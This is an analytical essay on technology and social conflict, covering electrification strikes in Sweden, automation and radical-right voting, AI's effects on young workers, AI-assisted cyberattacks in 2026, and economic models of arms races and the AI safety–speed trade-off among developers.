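Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo (2021), in *More Power to the People*, found that the workers who went on strike after electrification in Sweden were mostly not those whom machines had replaced. The Swedish state had built two large hydroelectric plants, on sites chosen mainly for their waterfalls, and wanted a line to join them. Parishes between the plants therefore got power early because of their location. Molinder and colleagues compared 192 of these parishes with the rest of a sample of 2,470, before and after the power arrived. Strikes rose by about 11 per cent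 and the number of strikers by about 42 per cent.

Most parishes had no strikes, so Molinder and colleagues analysed the logarithm of one plus the number of strikes. The 11 per cent rise is in that sum, so the rise in strikes themselves is larger. For a parish that averaged 0.3 strikes, the sum rises from 1.3 to about 1.44, which means about 0.44 strikes, an increase of nearly half.

Strikes for higher wages rose by almost 10 per cent, and strikes against wage cuts or layoffs by only 3 per cent. In their records, Molinder and colleagues could identify only two strikes meant to block a new technology. The labour force in the connected parishes grew by about 11 per cent, and the extra strikes came from industry and services, where employers wanted more workers. These workers went on strike because they had a good chance of winning, since they were harder to replace and a stoppage now left expensive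 equipment idle.

Farm labourers, whose jobs electric motors could take over, did not strike significantly more. They may have lacked the means to strike, since they had no lasting national union until 1918, while half of Sweden's metalworkers had joined a union by about 1900. The statistics also leave out violence, such as barn burning. The estimates are too imprecise to establish that wage demands rose more than defensive strikes did.

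Both the English and the Swedish studies link new technology to more conflict, but for nearly opposite reasons. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) helps describe the difference by dividing AI's effect on a firm's demand for workers into two parts. AI can make the whole firm more productive, which may lead the firm to hire more people of every kind, and it can take over tasks from particular kinds of worker. The threshing machine mainly took over tasks. Electricity did so on farms, but elsewhere it helped businesses grow. A general rule that predicts only more conflict would be correct in both cases, but a government would need very different policies for dismissed labourers and for confident metalworkers.

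### Robots and votes for the radical right

Workers who lose out to machines can also respond by voting. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated which jobs people with each voter's characteristics would probably have held before robots spread, because someone who would once have built cars may now be delivering food. They combined these estimates with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the voter's country was installing robots that year.

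People with more exposure were more likely to vote for the radical right. According to Bocconi University, where the three researchers work, someone three quarters of the way up the exposure scale was 3.5 percentage points more likely to do so than someone a quarter of the way up. This is a large difference, given that average support for these parties in the sample was about 5 per cent. More exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with democracy.

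Workers exposed to automation did not turn to the left, even though it usually promises to compensate them. *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), an earlier version of the research, suggests that such promises lost credibility as governments ran short of money after the financial crisis. Automation also shrank the unions that had tied factory workers to left-wing parties. People may also blame immigrants for what machines do. In an experiment the paper cites, participants laid off more immigrant workers when a company was automating than when it was restructuring for unspecified reasons. *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds* (Dolan, 2022) reports that the later study did find some increase in support for the radical left, but a smaller one. Stanig told Dolan that economic distress was one of several causes and need not be the main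 one.

This study comes closer than the other two to measuring pace, since the speed of robot adoption is part of its exposure score. But two people in the same country and year face the same speed, so the difference between their scores comes from their own characteristics and their region. A faster pace widens the differences between people. According to Bocconi University, the gap between the most and least exposed was just over 3 points in Lombardy in 2006 and up to 6.5 points in northern France in 2002, where the mix of industries and the pace of adoption produced bigger differences. Testing pace alone would require comparing similar workers in years of fast and slow robot adoption.

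Voting is also a mild form of conflict. It may make politics more hostile, but it gives people a way to act on their anger without resorting to arson.

### Young workers and AI

So far, AI looks more like the slow case in the invented example, in which employers dismiss few people but hire fewer newcomers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for firm-wide changes. Employment of experienced workers remained stable. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI does the work itself rather than helping a person do it.

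*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* was revised in August 2026 with data up to June. By a simpler measure, the gap for young workers had grown from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent. This does not mean that 19 per cent of them had lost their jobs to AI. 冷眸 (2026), in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, lists the study's own caveats: the gap shrinks after allowing for education, part of it had opened before generative AI was in wide use, and it is larger in the ADP data than in some national surveys. The essay adds that beginners used to learn by doing the simple tasks AI takes over, such as first drafts and spreadsheets.

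Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but it detected no fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad sign that AI had reduced hiring much, and young Canadians were also getting fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure to AI.

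Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, either compared with earlier summers or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but had stopped looking makes the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly either. These findings are compatible with the Stanford results, because a graduate who hoped to write software but ends up working in a shop is missing from the software payroll without being unemployed.

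In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in summer 2026, only about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9 per cent credited it with a promotion. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes the survey, which the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned. Three per cent of the sample is fewer than 40 people, so the true share could easily be 2 or 4 per cent. Workers may also not know why they lost a job, and the question would not count young people who were never hired.

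AI systems improved greatly between July 2025 and June 2026, while the American gap widened by four points. A change in one gap over eleven months is too little evidence to show how the pace of AI progress affects employment, let alone unrest.

### Protests against AI

The evidence on protest is thinner. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, gives some examples. To halt the development of the most advanced AI systems, people have gone on hunger strike and tried to corrupt the data that models learn from. American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI during their 2023 strike. Jedlička does not think protests are large enough yet to stop AI from spreading.

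These anecdotes illustrate what people are willing to do, but not how many are doing it or whether the number is growing. Caprettini and Voth could count riots parish by parish, and Molinder and colleagues could sort strikes by the workers' demands. A comparable record for AI would have to count events by the same rules every year, including years when AI was in the news less. Attacks on AI companies or their staff attract a lot of attention, so they are especially easy to mistake for a trend.

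The motives differ too. A hunger striker who fears that AI will destroy humanity may not be worried about jobs. Neighbours of a planned data centre may object to its noise or its use of water and electricity, as they would to any large factory. Of Jedlička's examples, the screenwriters' strike is the closest to a labour dispute, and it resembles the Swedish case more than the Kent one. The writers had a strong union and the studios still needed them, so they could bargain over the technology before it replaced them.

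### Conflict over a technology that has not arrived

Jedlička's main argument is that conflict may begin before machines can do what people fear. Many writers expect a technological singularity, a point at which AI progress becomes so rapid that it transforms society. Jedlička proposes a "social singularity", which happens when the *expectation* of such AI provokes a reaction strong enough to change how people develop, use or govern AI. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers wrongly believe a bank is failing, withdraw their money, and so cause the bank to fail.

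He criticises scenarios in which AI gradually takes over the economy, culture and government while people mostly look on. He thinks some people would defend the AI industry because they had come to depend on it for their living, while others would organise against it because they had lost work or control over their lives. Whether the public blamed AI for a layoff would matter more than whether AI had caused it. The survey of American workers makes this plausible, since many more people worry about losing their jobs to AI than report having lost one.

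If he is right, conflict depends on how fast people *expect* technology to advance. A forecast of very rapid progress could cause unrest even if progress turned out to be slow, and fast progress might cause none until people noticed it. The unrest could also prevent the singularity people expected, much as the Swing riots may have slowed mechanisation.

The comparison with a bank run is imperfect, because a customer gains by reaching the bank before the money runs out, while a worker who protests before many others are willing to join takes most of the risk and will probably achieve little. People who expect AI to take their jobs can also retrain, save money or vote for better unemployment insurance, so anticipating job losses could make the change more peaceful.

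Jedlička acknowledges that he offers historical analogies and a list of mechanisms, but no model that predicts when any of them will prevail. Unrest might come after years or decades of calm, and governments might suppress it and grow stronger. He also expects countries to differ, with Europe's welfare states perhaps better able to absorb job losses. This caution is reasonable, but it leaves his theory compatible with almost any course of events. It would be easier to test if he specified how widespread the expectation of advanced AI must be before conflict follows.

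### Lawyers without prospects

Peter Turchin, who studies the causes of revolutions and civil wars, thinks the highly educated are the people to watch. He points out that engines reduced the number of horses in the United States from 21 million to 3 million between 1900 and 1960, and no unrest followed because horses have no social power. Human workers have some power, but Turchin believes that angry masses rarely overthrow a government unless members of the elite organise and lead them. The Swing rioters fit this view. They were farm workers and village craftsmen, and the army put them down, although reforms followed.

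Potential leaders appear when a society trains more people for elite positions than it has positions to fill. Turchin calls this elite overproduction and regards it as the main force behind revolutions from 1848 to the Arab Spring of 2011. He worries most about American law graduates. The United States had 1.5 lawyers for every 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 by 2010. About half of new graduates' reported salaries cluster around $60,000 and about a quarter around $190,000, with almost none in between, so many graduates have large debts and disappointed hopes. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44 per cent of legal work. He expects a severe shock over about a decade, although he thinks people will eventually learn to work with the machines.

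Jedlička agrees that skilled professionals may be better placed to organise than the workers earlier machines displaced. The Swedish strikes also support the idea that people need some power before they can fight effectively. However, the metalworkers were using their power to get a share of the gains, and did not need a revolution.

The list of lawyers who led revolutions, including Robespierre, Lenin and Castro, is weaker evidence than it looks, because lawyers are common in politics even in peaceful countries. We would expect to find many of them on both sides of any upheaval. Automating 44 per cent of legal work need not eliminate 44 per cent of lawyers' jobs, because people might buy more legal services if they were cheaper. Turchin accepts that the number of Americans at the age most prone to unrest is falling, though he considers this less important than elite overproduction.

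One merit of his argument is that economists can test it. If AI is creating a class of frustrated graduates, more graduates should be unemployed or in jobs well below their training. Fairlie and Wu found no significant increase in graduate unemployment by the summer of 2026. Unemployment figures don't count graduates in jobs below their training, such as a law graduate serving coffee.

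## Adopting AI because rivals do

A farmer might buy a threshing machine because it saves on wages, regardless of what other farmers do. Firms also adopt technologies because rivals that have them are taking their customers. If a technology's only benefit is an advantage over rivals, that benefit disappears once the rivals adopt it too, and adoption becomes an arms race.

Suppose two firms each earn 100 a year. An AI system costs 5, and a firm that has it takes 20 from a rival that doesn't.

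| | B does not adopt | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not adopt** | 100, 100 | 80, 115 |
| **A adopts** | 115, 80 | 95, 95 |

A earns 15 more by adopting, whether or not B adopts, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore adopt, and each earns 95 instead of 100. This is the prisoner's dilemma again. The table leaves out customers, who may get a better service.

Now suppose firms have to replace the system whenever a new generation appears. Each firm spends an average of 1.25 a year if that happens every four years, and 5 a year if it happens every year. Faster progress therefore quadruples their spending, but they are still competing over the same 20 a year.

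There is a limit to how much firms would spend on keeping up. A firm that skips a generation loses 20 a year until the next one, so with yearly generations it would lose 20 to save 5. With a new generation every three months, it would lose 5 to save 5, and keeping up would cost each firm 20 a year, as much as the advantage is worth. If generations came any faster, a firm would do better to skip some.

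The trap disappears if each generation also adds more than 5 to the earnings of any firm that adopts it. If it adds 8, both firms end up with 103. They are still in a race, but both gain, and faster progress brings the gains sooner. The effect of faster progress therefore depends on how much of AI's benefit comes at a rival's expense.

### High-frequency trading

Economists have measured this kind of race most closely in financial markets, where high-frequency trading firms use computers to trade within tiny fractions of a second. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied a futures contract and a fund that both track the same index of large American companies. When the futures price rises, the fund's price follows after a short delay. A trader who buys the fund at the old price and sells the futures contract makes an almost riskless profit.

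Between 2005 and 2011, the median length of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from each stayed about the same, according to a summary by the Richmond Fed. Competition did not reduce the profit, as it normally would, because exchanges process orders one at a time. Even if every trader receives the news at the same moment and has identical equipment, one order comes first. Faster equipment changes who wins, but the winner's profit depends on how far prices have moved.

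Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, measured such races across a whole stock market. Ordinary trading records leave out failed orders, so they show the winner of a race but not the losers. The London Stock Exchange's message records include failed orders, and the researchers obtained 2.2 billion messages covering 43 trading days in autumn 2015 (NBER, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*).

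They found about 537 races a day in the average FTSE 100 stock, or roughly one a minute. The winner typically beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message had arrived slightly later than the loser's, but small random delays in the exchange's computers reversed the order. The average race was worth about £2, but races made up 22 per cent of trading volume, and the researchers estimated that about $5 billion a year was at stake in share markets worldwide.

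Other investors pay for these speed races. A firm that offers to buy and sell shares knows that faster traders will sometimes trade against its out-of-date prices, so it offers everyone slightly worse terms. Aquilina and colleagues put the cost at about 0.005 per cent, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. They estimated that ending the races would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17 per cent. Computers had made trading much cheaper overall, but most of that saving came by the mid-2000s, before traders were competing over millionths of a second. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which every firm has to pay for speed and investors bear the cost.

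These studies support the idea that a faster pace need not raise the stakes. They also contain no evidence that a race stops by itself as everyone gets faster, since the reward for being first remained. But they measured the profits at stake and not what firms spent on cables, microwave links and engineers, so we can't tell from them whether spending rose with pace. This rivalry also led to little social conflict. The writer Michael Lewis called the market rigged and regulators investigated, but a charge of 50p on £10,000 is unlikely to provoke protests.

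Budish and colleagues proposed changing the rules so that exchanges collect orders and process them together at fixed intervals, for example every tenth of a second. A lead of 10 millionths of a second would then matter only if the news arrived in the last 10 millionths of a second of an interval, or about one time in 10,000. Traders would stop gaining from tiny improvements in speed, and they would not have to trust each other to hold back. Few industries that are adopting AI have a central exchange that could change the rules for everyone at once.

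### The AI layoff trap

When employers replace workers with AI, they may shrink their own market, because workers are customers too. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a model in which firms know this and still automate too much.

In the model, several identical firms each decide what share of their jobs to give to AI. AI is cheaper than a worker, but each additional job is harder to automate than the last. Workers spend part of their pay on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover only part of their lost pay, through new work or benefits. In the basic version, the firms' owners buy none of the industry's products.

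The paper's illustrative numbers can be scaled to a wage of 100. AI does the same job for 30, so replacing a worker saves the firm 70. The worker recovers 30 of the lost pay and would have spent half of the other 70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses 35 in sales. Seven firms share the market equally, so the firm that replaced the worker loses only 5 of this. Its six rivals lose the other 30, which is an externality.

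If the cost of fitting AI into the business starts at zero and rises by 1 with each further per cent of jobs, each firm automates until that cost reaches its private benefit, 70 − 5, or 65 per cent of jobs. The firms' joint profits would be highest at 70 − 35, or 35 per cent. In general:

excess automation = lost sales per job × (1 − 1/number of firms) / rate at which integration gets harder

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that AI causes this problem when it displaces workers faster than the economy can reabsorb them. Their model has only one period, so the pace of job losses can affect the result only through the share of lost pay that workers recover. That share should fall if people lose jobs faster than new ones appear. The table keeps the other numbers the same.

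| Share of lost pay recovered | Lost sales per job | Jobs the firms automate | Best for joint profits | Tax that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 30% | 35 | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| 0% | 50 | 63% | 20% | 43 |

The firms hardly change their behaviour as workers' prospects get worse, although they would earn more by automating much less. If workers recover 30 per cent of their pay, the firms still earn slightly more than if none had automated, but if workers recover nothing, the firms earn less than before AI arrived. A faster pace can therefore turn a useful technology into one that leaves both workers and owners worse off.

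The proposed remedy is a tax on each automated job, equal to the sales that rivals lose as a result. In the middle row, a tax of 30 reduces a firm's benefit from 65 to 35, so it automates 35 per cent of jobs. The government could spend the revenue on retraining. This would help workers recover more of their pay, which would reduce the tax needed later.

Other policies do less in the model. A universal basic income gives people the same amount whether or not a firm automates, and a tax on profits takes the same share either way, so neither changes the firm's choice. Retraining and giving workers shares in their firms both narrow the gap. An agreement among firms would fail because each firm would gain by breaking it, and rivals could not easily see how much that firm had automated.

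More competition increases excess automation, because each firm bears a smaller share of the lost sales. A monopolist would bear all of them and automate the right amount. The excess also grows when AI produces more per job than a worker, because each firm sees a chance to take customers from the others. These gains cancel when all of them automate, like the 20 in the example above.

John Ganz, in his newsletter Unpopular Front, recognised Marx's idea that competition forces firms to act in ways that are rational for each firm but destructive for all of them. He also connected the model to John Maynard Keynes, who worried that economy-wide wage cuts would reduce demand, and to the economist James Crotty, who wrote about "competitively coerced investment". In Crotty's account, a company may buy a technology it thinks is overpriced because it fears what will happen if its rivals buy it first.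 Ganz finds the tax too mild and thinks society should coordinate investment itself.

The size of the externality is open to doubt. With the middle row's numbers, it would disappear if owners spent half of their savings from automation on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think owners are unlikely to spend that much, but the basic version of their model assumes they spend nothing. It is also hard to find a real industry that fits the model. An insurance clerk who loses her job probably spent very little of her pay on insurance, so insurers lose few sales. Firms in other industries lose more of her spending, but governments and central banks can act to support demand across the whole economy.

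Automation may also lower prices, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas grant that their money totals understate what consumers gain from more productive AI. They also acknowledge that a tax in one country could push automation abroad. To test their model, they suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, since ordinary models predict that cheaper technology raises profits. Job losses have not yet reached the scale needed for this test, they say, and the size of the danger is still unknown.

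### Whether rivals drive adoption

Both arguments assume that firms adopt AI partly because others do. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence on trading. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. His prediction may encourage other companies to follow, but it does not show that any have.

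Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a 2025 study by Li, Huang and Shi as evidence that competition speeds up adoption. But elsewhere they say the study found that firms under scrutiny over labour issues invested in AI automation in particular. That finding is evidence of pressure from publicity, which could affect even a firm with no rivals.

Some organisations seem to feel pressure to keep up. Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned organisations they might feel pushed into using new AI models to find flaws in their software. The NCSC advised them to ask first whether AI was the best way to improve their security. Finding more flaws can make an organisation less safe if it has nobody to fix them.

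Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor see arms races in law and scientific research. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that competition in these fields is so strong that productivity gains do not ultimately benefit society. If the lawyers on both sides of a case can write twice as many motions, the judge has twice as much to read and the same side may still win.

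Job applicants are in a similar position because a vacancy usually goes to one person. Suppose everyone uses AI to send ten times as many applications for the same number of jobs. Each application is then a tenth as likely to succeed, so each applicant's overall chance of getting a job stays the same. Someone who still writes by hand and sends only as many applications as before has a tenth of their former chance. Applicants might therefore feel forced to use AI, though this example doesn't show how many use it for that reason. They might also use it to save time or to describe their experience more clearly.

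Ganz thinks workers face the same pressure, and that many learn to use AI to stay employable even if they dislike it and doubt that it makes them better at their jobs. This is one writer's impression, but it is plausible for people who have seen their employer lay off colleagues.

Timing alone cannot show whether firms adopt AI because their rivals do. If two rivals adopt it in the same month, one may be copying the other, or both may find a newly released model useful. Each new release gives firms both reasons to adopt, so faster progress makes the two harder to separate. A convincing study would need firms whose rivals got access to AI earlier for an unrelated reason, such as a model that worked well in the rivals' language first.

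### Limits on the speed of adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that faster AI progress leads to equally fast change in society. They compare AI to electricity and expect its transformative effects to take decades. Narayanan's presentation for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the process into four stages, each with its own speed limit: researchers develop a new capability, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations adapt their structures and rules. Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that the speed of adoption depends on how quickly people can change their behaviour and organisations can find new business models.

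This matters to the proposed law because a model that hardly anyone uses cannot take many jobs or customers. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the pace of adoption should affect conflict more directly than the pace of development. They point out that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose them on any given day. In an American survey, most doctors used AI, but only 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the problems caused by failing to modernise it are now obvious.

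These figures are old for AI, and some newer ones suggest faster adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently had only 200 million a year later, which they took as a sign that growth slows once the curious have tried it. Growth then picked up, and OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. But user counts don't measure how long people use AI or what they use it for, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection to such figures.

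Changes inside companies are a better test. Salesforce had replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI agents by September 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. Block made its cuts the following February. Both companies were reorganising their work, the stage Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take longest. But they are technology companies, and an employer that wants to cut staff anyway may prefer to credit AI. The mixed employment figures in the previous section are more consistent with slow adoption across the economy and very fast adoption by a few companies.

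According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. By late 2026, AI agents were often finishing programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. This comes close to meeting his condition for software, but not yet for every kind of work. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects may start slowly and then speed up, so a slow start would not prove that AI resembles earlier technologies.

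Adoption can feel like a race even when it is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor first dismissed this feeling as a bias, but later found a good explanation for it. People who bought internet access in the 1990s had often waited years for prices to fall, and had tried it at work or at a friend's house. New AI capabilities become available to everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them, while others tell them they will be left behind. More frequent releases would increase this pressure even if most people kept deciding against the new tools.

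### AI-assisted cyberattacks in 2026

Some groups face fewer limits on how fast they can adopt AI. Criminals who use AI to break into computers need no approval from a regulator, and they lose little if the system makes mistakes. In February 2026 Chris Anley, the chief scientist of a security company that investigates break-ins, wrote in NCC Group's *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that his company saw little evidence of attackers using AI to carry out attacks. By November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026).

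The attackers were using software that security teams had built to test their own defences. They combined it with cheap open models, or with better models they accessed through illegal resellers. The NCSC found that they were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. But AI agents cost little to run and search faster and more thoroughly than people, so an exposed password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now turn up in minutes.

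Figures from Japan suggest a sharp increase too. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, as Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is at least seven times the earlier daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the total doesn't show how many. A single break-in at a company that serves many others could also produce many reports.

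Defenders have also been adopting AI. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in early November that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws at the time. This is compatible with the rise in cyberattacks that the NCSC described three weeks later, because attackers were mostly succeeding through old weaknesses that organisations had failed to fix.

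When attackers and defenders both adopt AI, their relative pace matters more than the overall pace. Suppose attackers need 30 days to exploit a new flaw and an organisation needs 20 days to fix it, so the organisation is safe. If AI makes attackers ten times faster and the organisation only four times faster, attackers need 3 days and the organisation needs 5, which leaves it exposed for 2 days despite its improvement. If both become ten times faster, the organisation stays safe because it needs 2 days and attackers need 3.

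Attackers seem to have the advantage for now. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that an attacker's agent can fail repeatedly with little consequence, while a defensive agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network does real harm. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet reliable. The British government has responded to the threat by designing a national defence system that uses AI agents, as Computer Weekly reported in July. When one side adopts AI, the other therefore has a reason to adopt it too, though most of the attackers are not states.

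The pace of AI progress probably contributed to these attacks, because capable models became cheap before many organisations had fixed weaknesses they had tolerated for years. But the NCSC thinks good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen, so organisations that were slow to improve their security are also responsible. Much of the harm is ordinary crime rather than conflict between social groups, although the FBI has warned that state-sponsored hackers use at least one of the same tools.

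According to a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, the advantage will probably be temporary. In the 2000s, people worried about easy-to-use hacking tools such as Metasploit, but serious defenders began testing their own systems with them, and the tools became standard for both attackers and defenders. The same may happen with AI, after a period when some organisations are exposed and cannot yet respond. That period would last longer if new models kept arriving before slower organisations had adjusted to the previous ones.

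## Models of the choice between speed and safety

A firm that buys AI to keep up with its rivals mostly risks its own profits. A company that builds AI may be able to finish sooner by testing less, and if that leads to a disaster, its rivals and the public suffer too. This choice between taking precautions and finishing sooner is called the safety–speed trade-off, and economists and AI researchers have built several mathematical models of it. The models show when faster progress would make a race worse, but they cannot show how dangerous AI is, because the researchers had to assume most of the numbers.

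### Patent races

These models grew out of the economics of patent races, in which several firms pursue the same invention and only the first gets the patent. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, each firm pays for all its research at the start. An extra rival lowers each firm's chance of winning, so each spends less, but the invention still arrives sooner because more firms are pursuing it. In 1980 Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption, having firms pay as they go until one wins. An extra rival then also shortens the time each firm expects to pay, so each spends more. Whether competition makes each firm try harder therefore depends on when firms pay for their research.

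In 1987, Christopher Harris and John Vickers modelled races with several stages. They found that the leader tries harder than the follower, and that both try hardest when they are close together. A game in which the first player to win three coin tosses takes a prize helps to explain why. At two–all, the next toss decides who wins. A player who leads two–nil takes the prize by winning the next toss, and still has a 75 per cent chance after losing it. That toss changes the leader's chances by only 25 percentage points, so neither player would try as hard to influence it.

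In older models of patent races, the losers waste their research money. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that research in these models creates no danger shared by all competitors.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI, in which the winner's AI may cause a disaster. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The losing teams' precautions do not affect this risk because those teams never finish building their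 AI.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus the teams' "enmity", which is 0 if they don't care who wins and 1 if a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability a team can have, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 0.1, the least capable team can beat the most capable one by being slightly less careful. If μ is 10, precautions rarely decide who wins.

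Suppose there are five teams, enmity is 1, μ is 2, and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point. Winning is worth *s*, the probability that the AI works, so the team gains *s*/2 of a point. But one time in five it would have won anyway, and then the cut only adds a point of risk, so the average loss is 1/5 of a point. The gain equals the loss when *s*/2 = 1/5, so every team chooses a safety of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Since all five teams cut safety equally, none improves its chance of winning.

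The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information can make a race more dangerous, which is more surprising than the same effect from hostility or extra competitors. Teams that know nothing all choose the same safety level, one that suits the average case. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When all teams know everything, the leading team cuts its safety until the team behind would gain nothing by trying to overtake. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, so a team that is 0.3 ahead takes only 30 per cent of the possible precautions. Safety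 is therefore lowest when the teams are closest, just as competition in patent races is most intense between close rivals.

The result on information has not held up in general. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled states racing for a dangerous military technology. States cut safety drastically when they discover that their capabilities are close, but they compete less when they discover a wide gap. This second effect was usually strong enough to make full information safer than each state knowing only its own capability. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to settle the result, and *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports the same. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the highest score always wins, which is the extreme case.

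Armstrong and colleagues left time out of their model. Each team chooses its level of safety once, and there is no finishing date, so a two-year race and a fifty-year race have the same result. The pace of progress could matter only by changing μ, the importance of skill relative to cutting corners. The danger would fall if fast progress let skilled teams pull far ahead, because cutting corners would then seldom change the winner, but it would rise if fast progress let latecomers catch up by copying.

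### Short races and long races

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) made the length of the race a variable. Two firms must complete a number of steps. They share some market income along the way, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. A safe firm pays for precautions and completes one step per round. An unsafe firm saves that cost and moves *s* times as fast, so if *s* is 1.5 it completes 90 steps in 60 rounds. But it has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. Each round, someone may also discover its behaviour, in which case it earns nothing that round.

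In a short race, the prize is worth far more than the income along the way. The next table shows what a firm earns per round when *s* is 1.5, scaled so that two safe firms earn 1 each.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe firm earns** | 1 | 0 |
| **Unsafe firm earns** | 3 × (1 − *p*) | 1.5 × (1 − *p*) |

An unsafe firm facing a safe one wins the whole prize instead of half and gets it 1.5 times as fast, so it earns three times as much as each of two safe firms would. Two unsafe firms split the prize but also get it 1.5 times as fast. Two safe firms therefore do better than two unsafe ones when 1 > 1.5 × (1 − *p*), or when *p* is more than one third. For a speed advantage of *s*, the threshold is 1 − 1/*s*.

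Han and colleagues then simulated a population of 100 firms that tend to imitate whichever firms earn more. The strategy that does better against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals usually spreads. Adding up each row gives 1 for a safe firm and 4.5 × (1 − *p*) for an unsafe one. Safe behaviour therefore spreads only when *p* is more than 78 per cent, or in general more than 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If the chance of disaster is below 33 per cent, firms cut corners and earn more by doing so. If it is above 78 per cent, they take precautions. Between 33 and 78 per cent, they cut corners although they would all earn more by being careful. Up to 67 per cent, this is a prisoner's dilemma. From 67 to 78 per cent, it is a stag hunt, because a firm no longer gains by cutting corners when its rival is careful. Firms still tend to cut corners in this range because a firm loses so much if it alone is careful.

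A small speed advantage is enough to cause this problem. If skipping precautions made a firm only 5 per cent faster, the range in which firms wrongly skip them would run from about 5 to 68 per cent. With five firms and the original speed advantage, the range runs from 33 to 94 per cent, because a single firm that skips precautions can take the prize.

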